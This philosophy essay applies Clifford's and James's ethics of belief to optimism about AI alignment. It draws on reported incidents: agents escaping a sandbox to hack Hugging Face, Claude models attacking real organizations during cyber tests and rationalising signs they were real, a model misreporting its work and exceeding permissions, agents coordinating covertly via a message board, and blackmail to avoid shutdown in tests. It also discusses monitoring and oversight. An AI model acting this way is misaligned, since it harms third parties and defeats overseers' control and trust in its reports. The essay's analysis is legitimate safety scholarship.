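# Evidence and practical reasons in belief about the prospects of AI alignment

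## The question, its terms and a worked example

The ethics of belief is the branch of philosophy that asks what people ought to believe and why. One of its long-running disputes concerns beliefs that would do good but that the evidence does not support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) gives the example of a man newly diagnosed with cancer who has read that patients who firmly believe they will survive are much more likely to do so. He wants to live, but neither he nor his doctors have enough evidence that he will. He seems to have a reason to believe he will survive, because the belief would help him, and a reason not to, because his evidence is insufficient.

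A similar dilemma can arise for people who work on AI alignment, the attempt to get advanced AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, reliably and without deception. The work is difficult and may fail. Some people who do it might work harder, or stay in the field longer, if they thought success more likely than their evidence suggests. Someone in this position who cares about the result has reason to want that extra confidence, because it could make success more likely. She also has reason to want an accurate view of the problem, because she will rely on it when she chooses projects, advises colleagues and judges whether a system is safe to release.

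### Credence, belief and evidence

Philosophers distinguish credence from outright belief. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Outright belief is holding a claim true. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain does not usually believe outright that it will, but she thinks rain more likely than not and takes an umbrella. Some philosophers hold that outright belief is just credence above a threshold, while others treat it as a separate state of mind. The difference matters for motivation because a person might gain a good deal from a higher credence that she will succeed without believing it outright.

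Evidence is whatever bears on whether a claim is true, including experimental results, arguments, testimony and facts about oneself. Facts about oneself complicate the cancer case because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the patient's knowledge that confidence improves survival may itself count as evidence that he will survive. His belief is self-fulfilling in the sense that holding it makes it more likely to be true. But if confidence would raise his chance of survival only from 30 to 40 percent, his evidence, including his own confidence, supports a credence of 0.4 rather than a firm belief that he will live.

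Evidentialism is the view that only evidence can justify a belief. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee gave the standard modern formulation in their 1985 paper "Evidentialism": an attitude toward a claim (believing it, disbelieving it or suspending judgement) is epistemically justified for a person at a time if and only if it fits the evidence she has at that time. This formulation concerns the evidence a person actually has, so it does not tell her how much more to gather. The word "epistemically" also limits it. A reader could accept Feldman and Conee's definition and still think that beliefs admit of some further, practical kind of justification. Evidentialism in the stronger sense used here denies this. (W. K. Clifford's principle of 1877, that believing anything on insufficient evidence is always wrong, adds a moral charge.)

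Pragmatism about belief is the view that the practical benefits of holding a belief can also be reasons to hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form of such a reason: if believing a claim is likely to bring about one of a person's ends, she has a prima facie obligation to believe it, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. The obligation is strongest when she cannot achieve the end any other way. A pragmatist can still be careful about evidence. William James, Clifford's best-known critic, allowed belief beyond the evidence only under strict conditions.

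Versions of this norm differ in how much the believer has to know. The least demanding version requires only that the belief would in fact serve her end. A more demanding one requires her to know what her end is and that the belief would serve it. An alignment researcher who asks whether she may be more hopeful would satisfy the more demanding version, but she would have the difficulty of holding the belief while aware that her evidence does not support it.

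### What to believe, what to do and what to bring about

Discussions of useful beliefs often treat three separate questions as one. In the cancer case, the questions are what the patient should believe about his survival, what he should do about his illness, and whether he should try to make himself believe that he will survive.

What he should do depends on the chances and the stakes, and he often does not need to be confident of success. If a treatment offers a 20 percent chance of survival and refusing it means certain death, he has good reason to take it even though he expects it to fail. Likewise, a person can give years to a project that she thinks will probably fail, if success would be worth enough.

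Trying to make himself believe is also an action, directed at his own mind. Few people can adopt a belief by deciding to, so he would need an indirect method, perhaps avoiding survival statistics or spending time with patients who recovered. Like any action, this has advantages and drawbacks. An evidentialist can therefore agree that the patient would be wise to do it and still hold that the resulting belief is unjustified. Evidentialists and pragmatists disagree about whether the benefit counts in favor of the belief itself.

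Keeping the questions apart also makes it possible to see easier options. Someone who wants a belief only for the behavior that goes with it may be able to get that behavior directly. For example, she could accept the claim, which means using it as a premise for planning whether or not she believes it.

### What "alignment is tractable" claims

The tractability of alignment is how likely it is that researchers can solve its core technical problems in time with the effort available. It therefore depends on how hard the problems are, how fast AI capabilities advance, and what people do. Tractability covers only the technical problems, so a developer could still release an unsafe system even if alignment proved tractable.

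Tractability in this sense differs from how much additional effort would help, since a problem with poor prospects might still respond strongly to more work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that "risk is very elastic to how much people try". Someone who agrees with him can think success is unlikely and still think that her own work matters a great deal.

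Informed people read the evidence on tractability very differently, even when they work at the same company. Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger both do alignment research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable. His main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI model tries to draw misaligned behavior out of another and a third grades the exchange. Scores on these audits improved markedly between the Claude models of May and November 2025, and simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one worrying class of behavior, which included blackmailing people to prevent a shutdown. Leike grants that nobody knows how to align systems whose actions humans cannot understand. But he thinks developers need only build a model that matches human alignment researchers and deserves more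 trust than they do, and that people will still be able to read and check its work. That model can then take on the harder problem.

Two months earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) had drawn a more cautious conclusion from much of the same evidence. He too considers current models "pretty well aligned", but he thinks developers have so far met only the easy version of the problem, because people can still read what models produce and the misaligned behavior found to date has been easy to recognize. Training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods has barely begun, and he expects it to reward the pursuit of resources and power. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from that source at 20 to 25 percent, and he still considers it the most concerning. He endorses the plan to automate alignment research but thinks the hard problems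 may arrive while the research still needs a lot of human involvement.

Much therefore depends on whether success with failures that people can check is evidence about failures that they cannot. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide the most direct evidence on failures that people can check. They had teams of AI agents work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's stated opinion) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on small models and refined them for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. In a comparison covering seven of the failures, the agents' best methods beat the best proposals from 28 experienced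 human researchers, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison with humans is weaker than it sounds. The human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so benefits from luck. Chen and colleagues decline to treat it as a direct contest. More importantly, every failure in the study already had a public benchmark. An earlier version had the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the new title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals" in its summary. The study supports Leike's claim that AI systems can take over the measurable parts of alignment research, but it does little to resolve Hubinger's worry.

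Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give a reason to be wary of extrapolating from such results. Deciding whether an advanced system is safe involves judgments that humans make badly and cannot easily check, such as how far a test on a weak model carries over to a strong one, or how much evidence several studies provide together when they share assumptions. Training rewards AI agents for work that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. The result could be a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. If so, favorable evidence about alignment could accumulate faster than alignment research makes progress.

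Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes the middle view that more capable models have also become better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. *Transcript*, by the forum user gustaf (2026), reports an August 2026 debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist, said that aligning superhuman systems is more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving signalled strong disagreement, although he also co-wrote the warning about automated alignment.

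Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a widely used method for training models on human feedback, is more worried than Leike. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarizes Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control superintelligence. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains Christiano's November 2026 lectures and an introduction by Rob Wiblin. It reports his estimate that the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if developers built AI as fast as they could. The lectures also draw on the Hugging Face hack, which Leike could not have considered in January. In that hack, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster running their evaluation.

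These people are not all estimating the same thing, and their figures do not combine into a single probability that researchers will solve alignment in time. Disagreement among experts is part of the evidence a person has to take into account, and it does not entitle her to pick whichever figure she finds most encouraging.

### The researcher at 0.2 and 0.6

Suppose a researcher has weighed all this, and her evidence supports a credence of 0.2 that the field will solve alignment in time. Suppose she also knows that she would do a quarter more work if her credence were 0.6. May she hold a credence of 0.6?

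Her extra work makes success slightly more likely, so her case resembles the patient's, but the effect is far too small to raise the chance to 0.6. If a quarter more work from one person raised the field's chance of success from 0.200 to 0.201 (a generous assumption), her evidence would support 0.201. Even if all her colleagues also became more hopeful and worked a quarter more, 0.6 would be accurate only if their combined extra work tripled the chance of success.

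The cost in accuracy is easy to calculate. A common measure of the inaccuracy of a credence is the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the evidence supports a probability *p* and a person holds credence *c*, her expected inaccuracy is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)².

The expression is smallest when *c* equals *p*. If *p* is 0.2, the expected inaccuracy is 0.16 for a credence of 0.2 and 0.32 for a credence of 0.6. Given her evidence, the researcher would double her expected inaccuracy by raising her credence from 0.2 to 0.6.

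She may think this a worthwhile exchange for a quarter more work. Whether it is depends partly on what else she uses the credence for. Suppose she can choose between two projects. The first produces 10 units of value if the field solves alignment in time and nothing otherwise. The second prepares for failure, and produces 5 units if the field does not solve alignment in time and nothing otherwise. At a credence of 0.2, the first project has an expected value of 2 and the second an expected value of 4, so she picks the second. At 0.6, the values are 6 and 2, so she picks the first. If output rises in proportion to work, her extra quarter raises the first project's expected value, judged by her actual evidence, from 2 to 2.5, which is still less than the 4 she could have expected from the second. If only the first project were open to her, the same inflated credence would be a gain, because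 it would raise the expected value of her work from 2 to 2.5.

The three questions are distinct here, much as they were for the patient. An evidentialist will say that she may not hold 0.6, even if the gain is real, because her evidence fits 0.2. A pragmatist will count the additional work in favor of 0.6 and weigh it against drawbacks such as the wrong choice of project. Whether she should cultivate the higher credence, for instance by reading only hopeful assessments, is a question about an action and its consequences. What work she should do is a third question. If an hour of her effort raises the chance of success enough to justify the hour, then it is worth working at a credence of 0.2. In that case the missing quarter is an effect of discouragement and is not evidence about the value of the work.

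The size of any such motivational effect is an empirical question, and the figure of a quarter is assumed for the sake of argument. The direction of the effect could also vary between people. A researcher who thinks the problem will probably be solved might decide that others are handling it and work less, while alarm can prompt people to act. Leike, for example, recalls that the trend made him nervous enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo about it. A researcher who would work equally hard at either credence gains no motivation from adopting 0.6 to offset the loss in accuracy.

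## Clifford's ship-owner and the AI developer confident in its safety measures

The researcher who raised her credence from 0.2 to 0.6 would mostly harm her own work, but when the person with the convenient belief also decides whether something is safe, other people bear the risk. W. K. Clifford, an English mathematician, built the best-known argument for evidentialism on a case of this kind. He read his paper to the Metaphysical Society, a Victorian debating club, in April 1876 and published it as "The Ethics of Belief" in 1877. Religion was a main target. Bivona, in *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876*, describes Clifford as the most controversial agnostic of the period.

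### The ship that sinks and the ship that arrives

A ship-owner is about to send an emigrant ship to sea. The ship is old and not very well built, and it has often needed repairs. He has heard doubts about whether it is seaworthy, and they make him unhappy because a proper overhaul would be expensive. Before the ship sails, he talks himself out of these doubts. He reasons that it has survived many voyages and storms, so it will survive this one. He trusts Providence to protect the families on board, and he dismisses his suspicions about the builders as ungenerous. By the time the ship leaves, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

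Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths. He grants that the conviction was sincere but thinks this does not excuse the owner, who "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". The owner formed his belief by stifling doubts he should have investigated. He did this knowingly, so he is responsible for his state of mind even if by the end he could not think otherwise.

In this verdict, Clifford criticizes both the owner's evidence and how he arrived at his belief. The owner had some evidence, since a long record of safe voyages does suggest a sound ship. According to a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of another success after *n* successes and no failures is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), if nothing else is known and the chance stays the same each time. After 50 safe voyages, the chance of disaster on the next is therefore about 2 percent. With 400 people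 on board, that is an expected loss of nearly eight lives, which hardly supports a conviction that the ship is thoroughly safe. The true risk is probably higher, because hulls wear out. Clifford lets people go beyond experience by assuming that what they do not know is like what they do know, but an aging ship is less and less like the ship that made the earlier voyages.

The complaint about how the ship-owner arrived at his belief is separate. If nobody had ever raised a doubt and he had simply assumed that his ship was sound, he would have stifled nothing but would still have failed to investigate. Clifford's standard covers this fault because he thinks people must earn their beliefs by investigation, whereas Feldman and Conee's definition of justification sets no duty to gather evidence. "It is never lawful to stifle a doubt", Clifford writes, because either the inquiry already made can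 answer the doubt or the doubt shows that the inquiry was incomplete.

Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship is sound and completes this voyage and many more. He thinks the owner is just as guilty, even though no one finds out. What matters is how the owner got his belief, not whether it turned out to be true.

Clifford's verdict that the owner is equally guilty if the ship arrives safely seems right as a judgment of the decision, since the owner had the same evidence and took the same risk in both versions, but it is less obviously right as a judgment of the man. Clifford calls him guilty of the passengers' deaths when the ship sinks, but nobody dies when the ship arrives safely, so the guilt common to both versions must be that of exposing people to a danger he had no right to dismiss. Philosophers disagree about whether bad results add to a person's blame (the problem of moral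 luck), but Clifford's argument does not depend on the answer. It requires only that a safe arrival does not show that the inspection was unnecessary.

### The belief, the inspection and the sailing

Clifford considers the objection that the owner's fault was to send the ship out uninspected, and that the belief itself did no harm. He imagines an owner who is certain that his ship is sound but has it inspected anyway because so many lives depend on it. Clifford agrees that this owner acts rightly, and that even someone who cannot give up a belief can still choose to investigate.

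Other variations strengthen the objection. An owner might believe, on excellent evidence, that his ship has a one in ten chance of sinking, and send her out without telling the passengers. His belief is faultless, but he is at least as guilty as Clifford's owner. Another owner might deceive himself about his ship in a port where the authorities inspect every ship, and so put nobody in danger. Clifford's owner therefore seems to be blameworthy mostly for sending his ship out without an inspection, rather than for his belief.

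Clifford replies that nobody can condemn the action without also condemning the belief. A person who holds a strong belief, or even wishes to hold it, cannot investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. By deceiving himself, the owner has made himself unfit to carry out the inspection he owes his passengers. Clifford adds that every real belief affects conduct sooner or later, because it joins the beliefs that guide everything a person does.

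The claim about unfair investigation is psychological, and it is plausible for an owner who examines his own ship. It is much weaker if the inspector has no stake in the answer. Clifford's reply is therefore a reason for the owner to form his beliefs carefully and for everyone else not to leave the inspection to him.

### From one ship to every belief

Clifford concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He argues from the ship-owner and a second case, in which agitators on an island accuse members of a religious group of stealing children, though a fair inquiry would easily have shown that the accused were innocent. In both cases, he says, it was wrong to hold the belief because it was of great importance to other people. He extends this judgment to all beliefs because he thinks every belief affects others, by shaping the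 believer's conduct and the ideas that a society holds in common.

The premise that no belief is insignificant is too strong. Oliveira (2021), in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, reports a counterexample from the philosopher Susan Haack, in which a shopper harms nobody by uncritically believing that the apples she has just picked are the best in the supermarket. Feldman offers a case much like that of the cancer patient described earlier, in which only the patient's survival is at stake. Both remain sympathetic to evidentialism and think such beliefs fall short by epistemic standards without being morally wrong.

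Clifford also argues that each unsupported belief makes the believer more credulous, just as a theft makes the thief dishonest even if the victim never misses the money and so isn't harmed. Credulous people, he thinks, encourage others to lie to them. Stephen Grimm, whom Oliveira cites as a modern ally of Clifford, defends part of this view. Grimm argues that anyone may become someone else's source of information, so everyone owes others some care about what they believe.

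These arguments show that unsupported beliefs tend to do harm. Whether one hopeful belief makes a person generally credulous is an empirical question, and even if it does, a large enough benefit might outweigh the harm. Clifford answers that people should not do evil so that good may come of it, but this assumes that holding the belief is evil. Because he rests his case on the effects of belief, he also invites pragmatists such as James to count the good effects.

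A narrower principle still holds, namely that someone whose belief will guide decisions about other people's safety should not silence doubts about it, and should look into them before relying on it. This principle covers the ship-owner and an alignment researcher whose optimism influences her advice on whether to release a system. It does not obviously cover a researcher whose optimism only motivates her to work, although she may have trouble confining it to that role. In the earlier example, the credence that made her work harder also made her choose the wrong project.

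The narrower principle permits taking risks. Clifford says people often have a duty to act on probabilities when their evidence does not yet justify belief, because acting and observing the results is how they get better evidence.

### What Anthropic believed about its test environments

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can carry out cyberattacks. They usually run these tests in closed computer environments and switch off some safeguards to see everything the model can do. The tests are safe only if the environment is closed. In July 2026, two developers discovered that some of their test environments had not been closed.

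Anthropic believed that the cybersecurity test environments had no internet access, and told the models so. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, had left machines connected. Neither company knew until late July, after Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations that had nothing to do with the tests.

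Anthropic's account suggests that it relied mainly on its understanding of what Irregular had set up. Clifford allows people to believe what others tell them if they have reasonable grounds to think the speaker is honest and knows the subject, and a specialist in test environments would normally qualify. But Anthropic also lists checks that the two companies could have made, including testing every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the runs live and reading more of the transcripts. Testing the connections directly, which corresponds to the ship-owner examining the hull, would have been far more informative than reading a sample of transcripts. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later reviewed, so someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had only about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six.

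Nothing in the account suggests that anyone at Anthropic raised a doubt before July and set it aside. The company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and it stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. On this evidence the error was honest, and Anthropic resembles the owner who never thought to look. But some of the relevant evidence was in Anthropic's own files. In five of the six runs, the model eventually concluded that its target was real. Feldman and Conee would arguably not count unread transcripts as evidence the company had, so its belief could have been justified even though its inquiry was inadequate. Clifford would judge Anthropic more harshly, because it had not earned the belief by investigation.

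The review was incomplete at first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and so relied on an AI-run search, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Until August, that run had in effect counted as a safe voyage. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

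The company's interpretation also became less favorable. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named the security failure and two alignment problems, including "motivated reasoning" by the models. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026), the company also admitted that it had taken on trust what Claude said about its own beliefs.

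One of those models, Claude Mythos 5, resembled the ship-owner more than either company did. Early in its run, it wrote that a step it was considering would be a real and unacceptable attack if the network were real. It later explained away signs that the network was real, partly by treating the 2026 date on the systems as proof of a staged exercise, and did not reconsider when further signs appeared.

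### What OpenAI believed, and who had doubts

OpenAI had both better grounds for confidence and more warnings than Anthropic. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated its sandbox, the closed environment where its AI agents worked. The agents still got out through flaws nobody had known about, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

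Passing its tests is evidence that a sandbox will contain the next model only if that model is relevantly like those the tests were designed for. Clifford discusses a similar inference about the spectroscope, an instrument that identifies substances by their light. Scientists had checked it against substances on Earth, but before trusting its readings of the sun they needed a reason to think it would work the same way there. OpenAI needed a comparable reason to think its validation would carry over to agents better at finding new flaws.

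Some OpenAI staff had already seen the controls fail. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to the message board. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, after an outage, the security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the affected service, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI says the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

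The June decision is the clearest instance at either company of staff setting aside a doubt. It does not show that anyone deceived themselves. Axios does not report the staff's reasons, and they may have judged in good faith that the problem was minor. The July repair was also more than Clifford's owner ever did. But it did not answer the question that the May observations had raised, which was whether the sandbox could contain these agents at all. By Clifford's rule, the inquiry was incomplete. OpenAI now accepts much of this criticism, and its summary says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". (The technical report, as Axios quotes it, says only that they "could have".)

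OpenAI also had a tool that might have settled the doubt. The company was already monitoring models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

Outside investigators have not established how the company handled its early doubts. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organization, published a 91-page analysis of the attack, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the observations in May and the alert in June, when acting on a doubt could have done the most good.

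### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that doubts about safety had led it to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. It did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of alignment, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. But it was better at completing demanding work without help, so OpenAI gave up a more capable product. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often introduced new models.

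OpenAI could have reassured itself with a recent success. Earlier that month, its *GPT-6 Astra* had described the model of that name as the company's "most aligned" yet. It cited a new test, informed by the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model would go beyond its authorized target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Reasoning like the ship-owner, OpenAI would have expected the next model to be at least as good. Instead, it tested that model and acted on the disappointing result. The perfect score was in any case a narrow basis for confidence. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations.

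The company had also begun to respond differently to alarms. On 20 September a model in training got around its internet restrictions. Mint reports that monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. In June, by contrast, staff had let the evaluation continue.

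Withholding a release prevents only the harms that would have followed from it. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the company wants its models to be safe internally too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. The attack on Hugging Face and the Anthropic incidents all happened during testing, so a high bar for shipping did not protect outsiders.

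OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the new model's cybersecurity risk as "critical". It is also the company's first public model at the "high" level for speeding up AI development, and OpenAI has extended its monitoring and tightened its filters. Neither this report nor IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), which covers performance and price, says how the model did on the kinds of honesty and permission tests whose results kept its predecessor from release. OpenAI may well have fixed those faults in seven weeks. But a launch without trouble would not show that it had good grounds to think so, just as a safe arrival would not show that the ship-owner had good grounds to trust his ship.

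### How far the comparison holds

AI developers' situation resembles that of Clifford's ship-owner in several ways. Both pay for precautions and profit from going ahead. OpenAI says that its response to the July attack significantly hindered its research and delayed it. In both cases, the people in danger have not agreed to the risk. Clifford's emigrants at least chose to board a ship, whereas the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into did not know that a test was taking place. Like the ship-owner, Anthropic could also look back on a record without known trouble, in its case cyber evaluations since February 2025, but the January incident shows that this record was reassuring partly because nobody had examined it closely.

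The comparison is weaker when it treats a company as a single believer, because the ship-owner hears the doubts and silences them himself. At OpenAI, one team saw warning signs in May, on-call staff assessed an alert in June, and the leaders of the July response did not know what the May team had seen. The company could carry on as if there were no doubt even if nobody there had suppressed any. Anthropic shared its mistaken belief with Irregular, which later traced incidents at several customers to the same problem, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

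In such cases, Clifford's advice to individuals is less useful than rules about who must hear of a doubt and who can stop a run. Under a rule OpenAI has introduced, staff are supposed to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the burden of proof is on those who want to continue.

Both developers have also been far more open than the ship-owner. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about the intrusions, since neither of the two organizations it had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed them. It also issues risk reports about its models, and METR has reviewed part of one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic had the right to veto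 or redact their review, though it made no redactions. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that Anthropic has more recently given METR researchers the same access to its systems as employees.

Outside reviewers, if independent enough, are the practical remedy for the unfair investigation that worried Clifford. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies accept this oversight voluntarily and keep considerable control over what outsiders can examine. Accenture, the first firm Anthropic named to place evaluators inside the company, was already its business partner.

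The biggest difference is in what an inspection can establish. Shipwrights in Clifford's day could examine a hull, and engineers today can check whether a machine is connected to the internet, so the comparison is close on that question. But nobody yet has a way to inspect a new model and establish that it will stay within its instructions in every situation. Developers run evaluations because they do not know what a model will do, so in these incidents the evaluation itself was dangerous, as the voyage was in Clifford's example.

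Clifford allows people to act on probabilities while they are still in doubt, and this applies to such tests. A developer can run a risky evaluation without believing that the sandbox will hold, and keeping that doubt in mind gives it more reason to watch closely and stop early. How much evidence it needs before going ahead may depend on the stakes. Confidence in the sandbox did not make these tests work better. A belief that improves the believer's own performance is harder for Clifford to dismiss.

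## James's mountain climber and the researcher who needs confidence to work

William James, the American philosopher and psychologist who wrote the classic reply to Clifford, gave the best-known example of a belief that improves the believer's performance. A climber in the Alps can get off a ledge only by making a dangerous leap, and he has no evidence that he can do it because he has never attempted one like it. If he trusts himself, his confidence steadies him and he may well get across. If he doubts himself, or has just read Clifford and feels he has no right to rely on an untested assumption, he hesitates until he is worn out, then jumps in desperation and falls. The climber appears in "The Sentiment of Rationality" and again in "Is Life Worth Living?", both of which James reprinted in *The Will to Believe* (1897).

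*The Will to Believe* (1896), the title essay of that book, contains James's reply to Clifford but not the climber. It ends with a passage by the judge James Fitzjames Stephen about people on a mountain pass in blinding snow. They will freeze if they stand still and fall to their deaths if they take the wrong path, and they do not know whether any path is right.

The two mountain scenes illustrate different arguments. The travelers illustrate the argument from undecidable questions. They have to choose a path because the evidence does not settle the question and waiting is as dangerous as choosing badly, but their confidence has no effect on where the paths lead. The climber illustrates the argument from self-fulfilling belief, because his confidence affects how well he jumps and so helps determine whether he gets across. A researcher who wants to believe that alignment is tractable could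 appeal to either argument, but each has its own conditions.

### Live, forced and momentous options

James calls anything that someone might propose for belief a hypothesis, and a choice between two hypotheses an option. He calls an option genuine if it is live, forced and momentous. An option is live if both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities, and forced if she cannot avoid choosing. Whether to go out with or without an umbrella is not a forced option, because she can stay at home. An option is momentous if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and she cannot easily reverse the decision, as in James's example of an invitation to join a North Pole expedition. A chemist who spends a year testing a hypothesis faces a trivial option, because he loses only his time if the experiments settle nothing.

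James argues that when a genuine option "cannot by its nature be decided on intellectual grounds", a person's hopes, fears and desires (her "passional nature") may decide it, and in fact must. He adds that a decision to leave the question open also comes from her passional nature and carries the same risk of missing the truth.

This reasoning depends on a distinction between two aims, gaining truth and avoiding error. Someone who believed nothing would avoid every error and miss every truth. Clifford puts the avoidance of error first, and James thinks this expresses a private horror of being fooled that other people need not share. He compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to keep out of battle forever so that nobody risks a wound. (Philosophers have since given the two aims a mathematical form, which matters for the forecasters discussed later.)

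James's permission is narrower than the title of his essay suggests. He excludes almost all scientific questions, because in dealing with nature we are "recorders, not makers, of the truth" and seldom need to decide quickly. He also insists that any belief remain open to correction by later experience.

But James adds that indifference is a handicap in making discoveries. He thinks the most useful investigator has an eager interest in one side of the question and an equally keen fear of deceiving himself. A hopeful alignment researcher can fit this description without believing anything beyond her evidence, since her hope can motivate her to investigate while she bases her conclusion on the results.

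### Whether "alignment is tractable" qualifies

The option is live for many people in the field. Leike and Hubinger interpret much of the same evidence differently, and a researcher who has followed both will probably find neither view absurd. But for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, the hopeful hypothesis may be close to dead.

Whether the option is momentous depends on what she is choosing. The fate of alignment is momentous, but one researcher's credence about it is easy to reverse. If she adopts 0.6 and the evidence looks worse next year, she can lower it, much as the chemist can drop his hypothesis. The stakes are higher if her belief determines whether she joins the field. The period in which technical work can make a difference may be short, and if she spends it in another career, she may not get another chance to contribute.

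The requirement that the option be forced is harder to apply, because taken literally it excludes very little. Princeton University's *The Will to Believe*, a set of lecture notes on James, points out that any choice between doing something now and not doing it is forced, since declining is itself one of the options. "Believe that alignment is tractable, or don't" has this form, but so does "believe that it will rain, or don't". James's discussion of religion suggests a more demanding test. He argues that a skeptic who waits for evidence of God loses the benefits of faith just as surely as someone who disbelieves. On this test, an option is forced if suspending judgment forfeits the benefits of believing.

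The researcher described earlier would still do most of her work under the middle position. She does a quarter more work at a credence of 0.6 than at 0.2, so at 0.2 she does 80 percent as much. A credence of 0.3 or 0.4 might also give her part of the gain. James measures belief by willingness to act, and holds that any willingness to act involves some tendency to believe. By that measure, a person who devotes her career to alignment at a credence of 0.2 already has much of the faith he wants to defend.

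A defender of James could answer that people differ, and that some cannot keep going at odds they consider poor. Such a person does no work on alignment at a credence of 0.2, and intermediate credences may not help her either. Her career decisions also tend to be all or nothing, because she either takes the job or does not. That choice is forced, but it is a choice about what to do, as it is for the travelers on the pass. If they think the left path has a 40 percent chance of being safe, the right path 30 percent, and standing still none, they should go left, and they can do so while thinking it is probably the wrong way. The discouraged researcher needs a way to act on poor odds, and a higher credence is only one way to get it.

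James also requires that evidence be unable to decide the question. This is the most serious obstacle, because new evidence about alignment keeps appearing. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) revisits the tests in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed fictional engineers in up to 96 percent of cases to avoid being shut down. According to the company, Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never done this in the same test. A researcher who learned this should probably have become slightly more hopeful, though much less so if she thought the training had only taught the models to pass tests of this kind. Either way, she would be judging on intellectual grounds.

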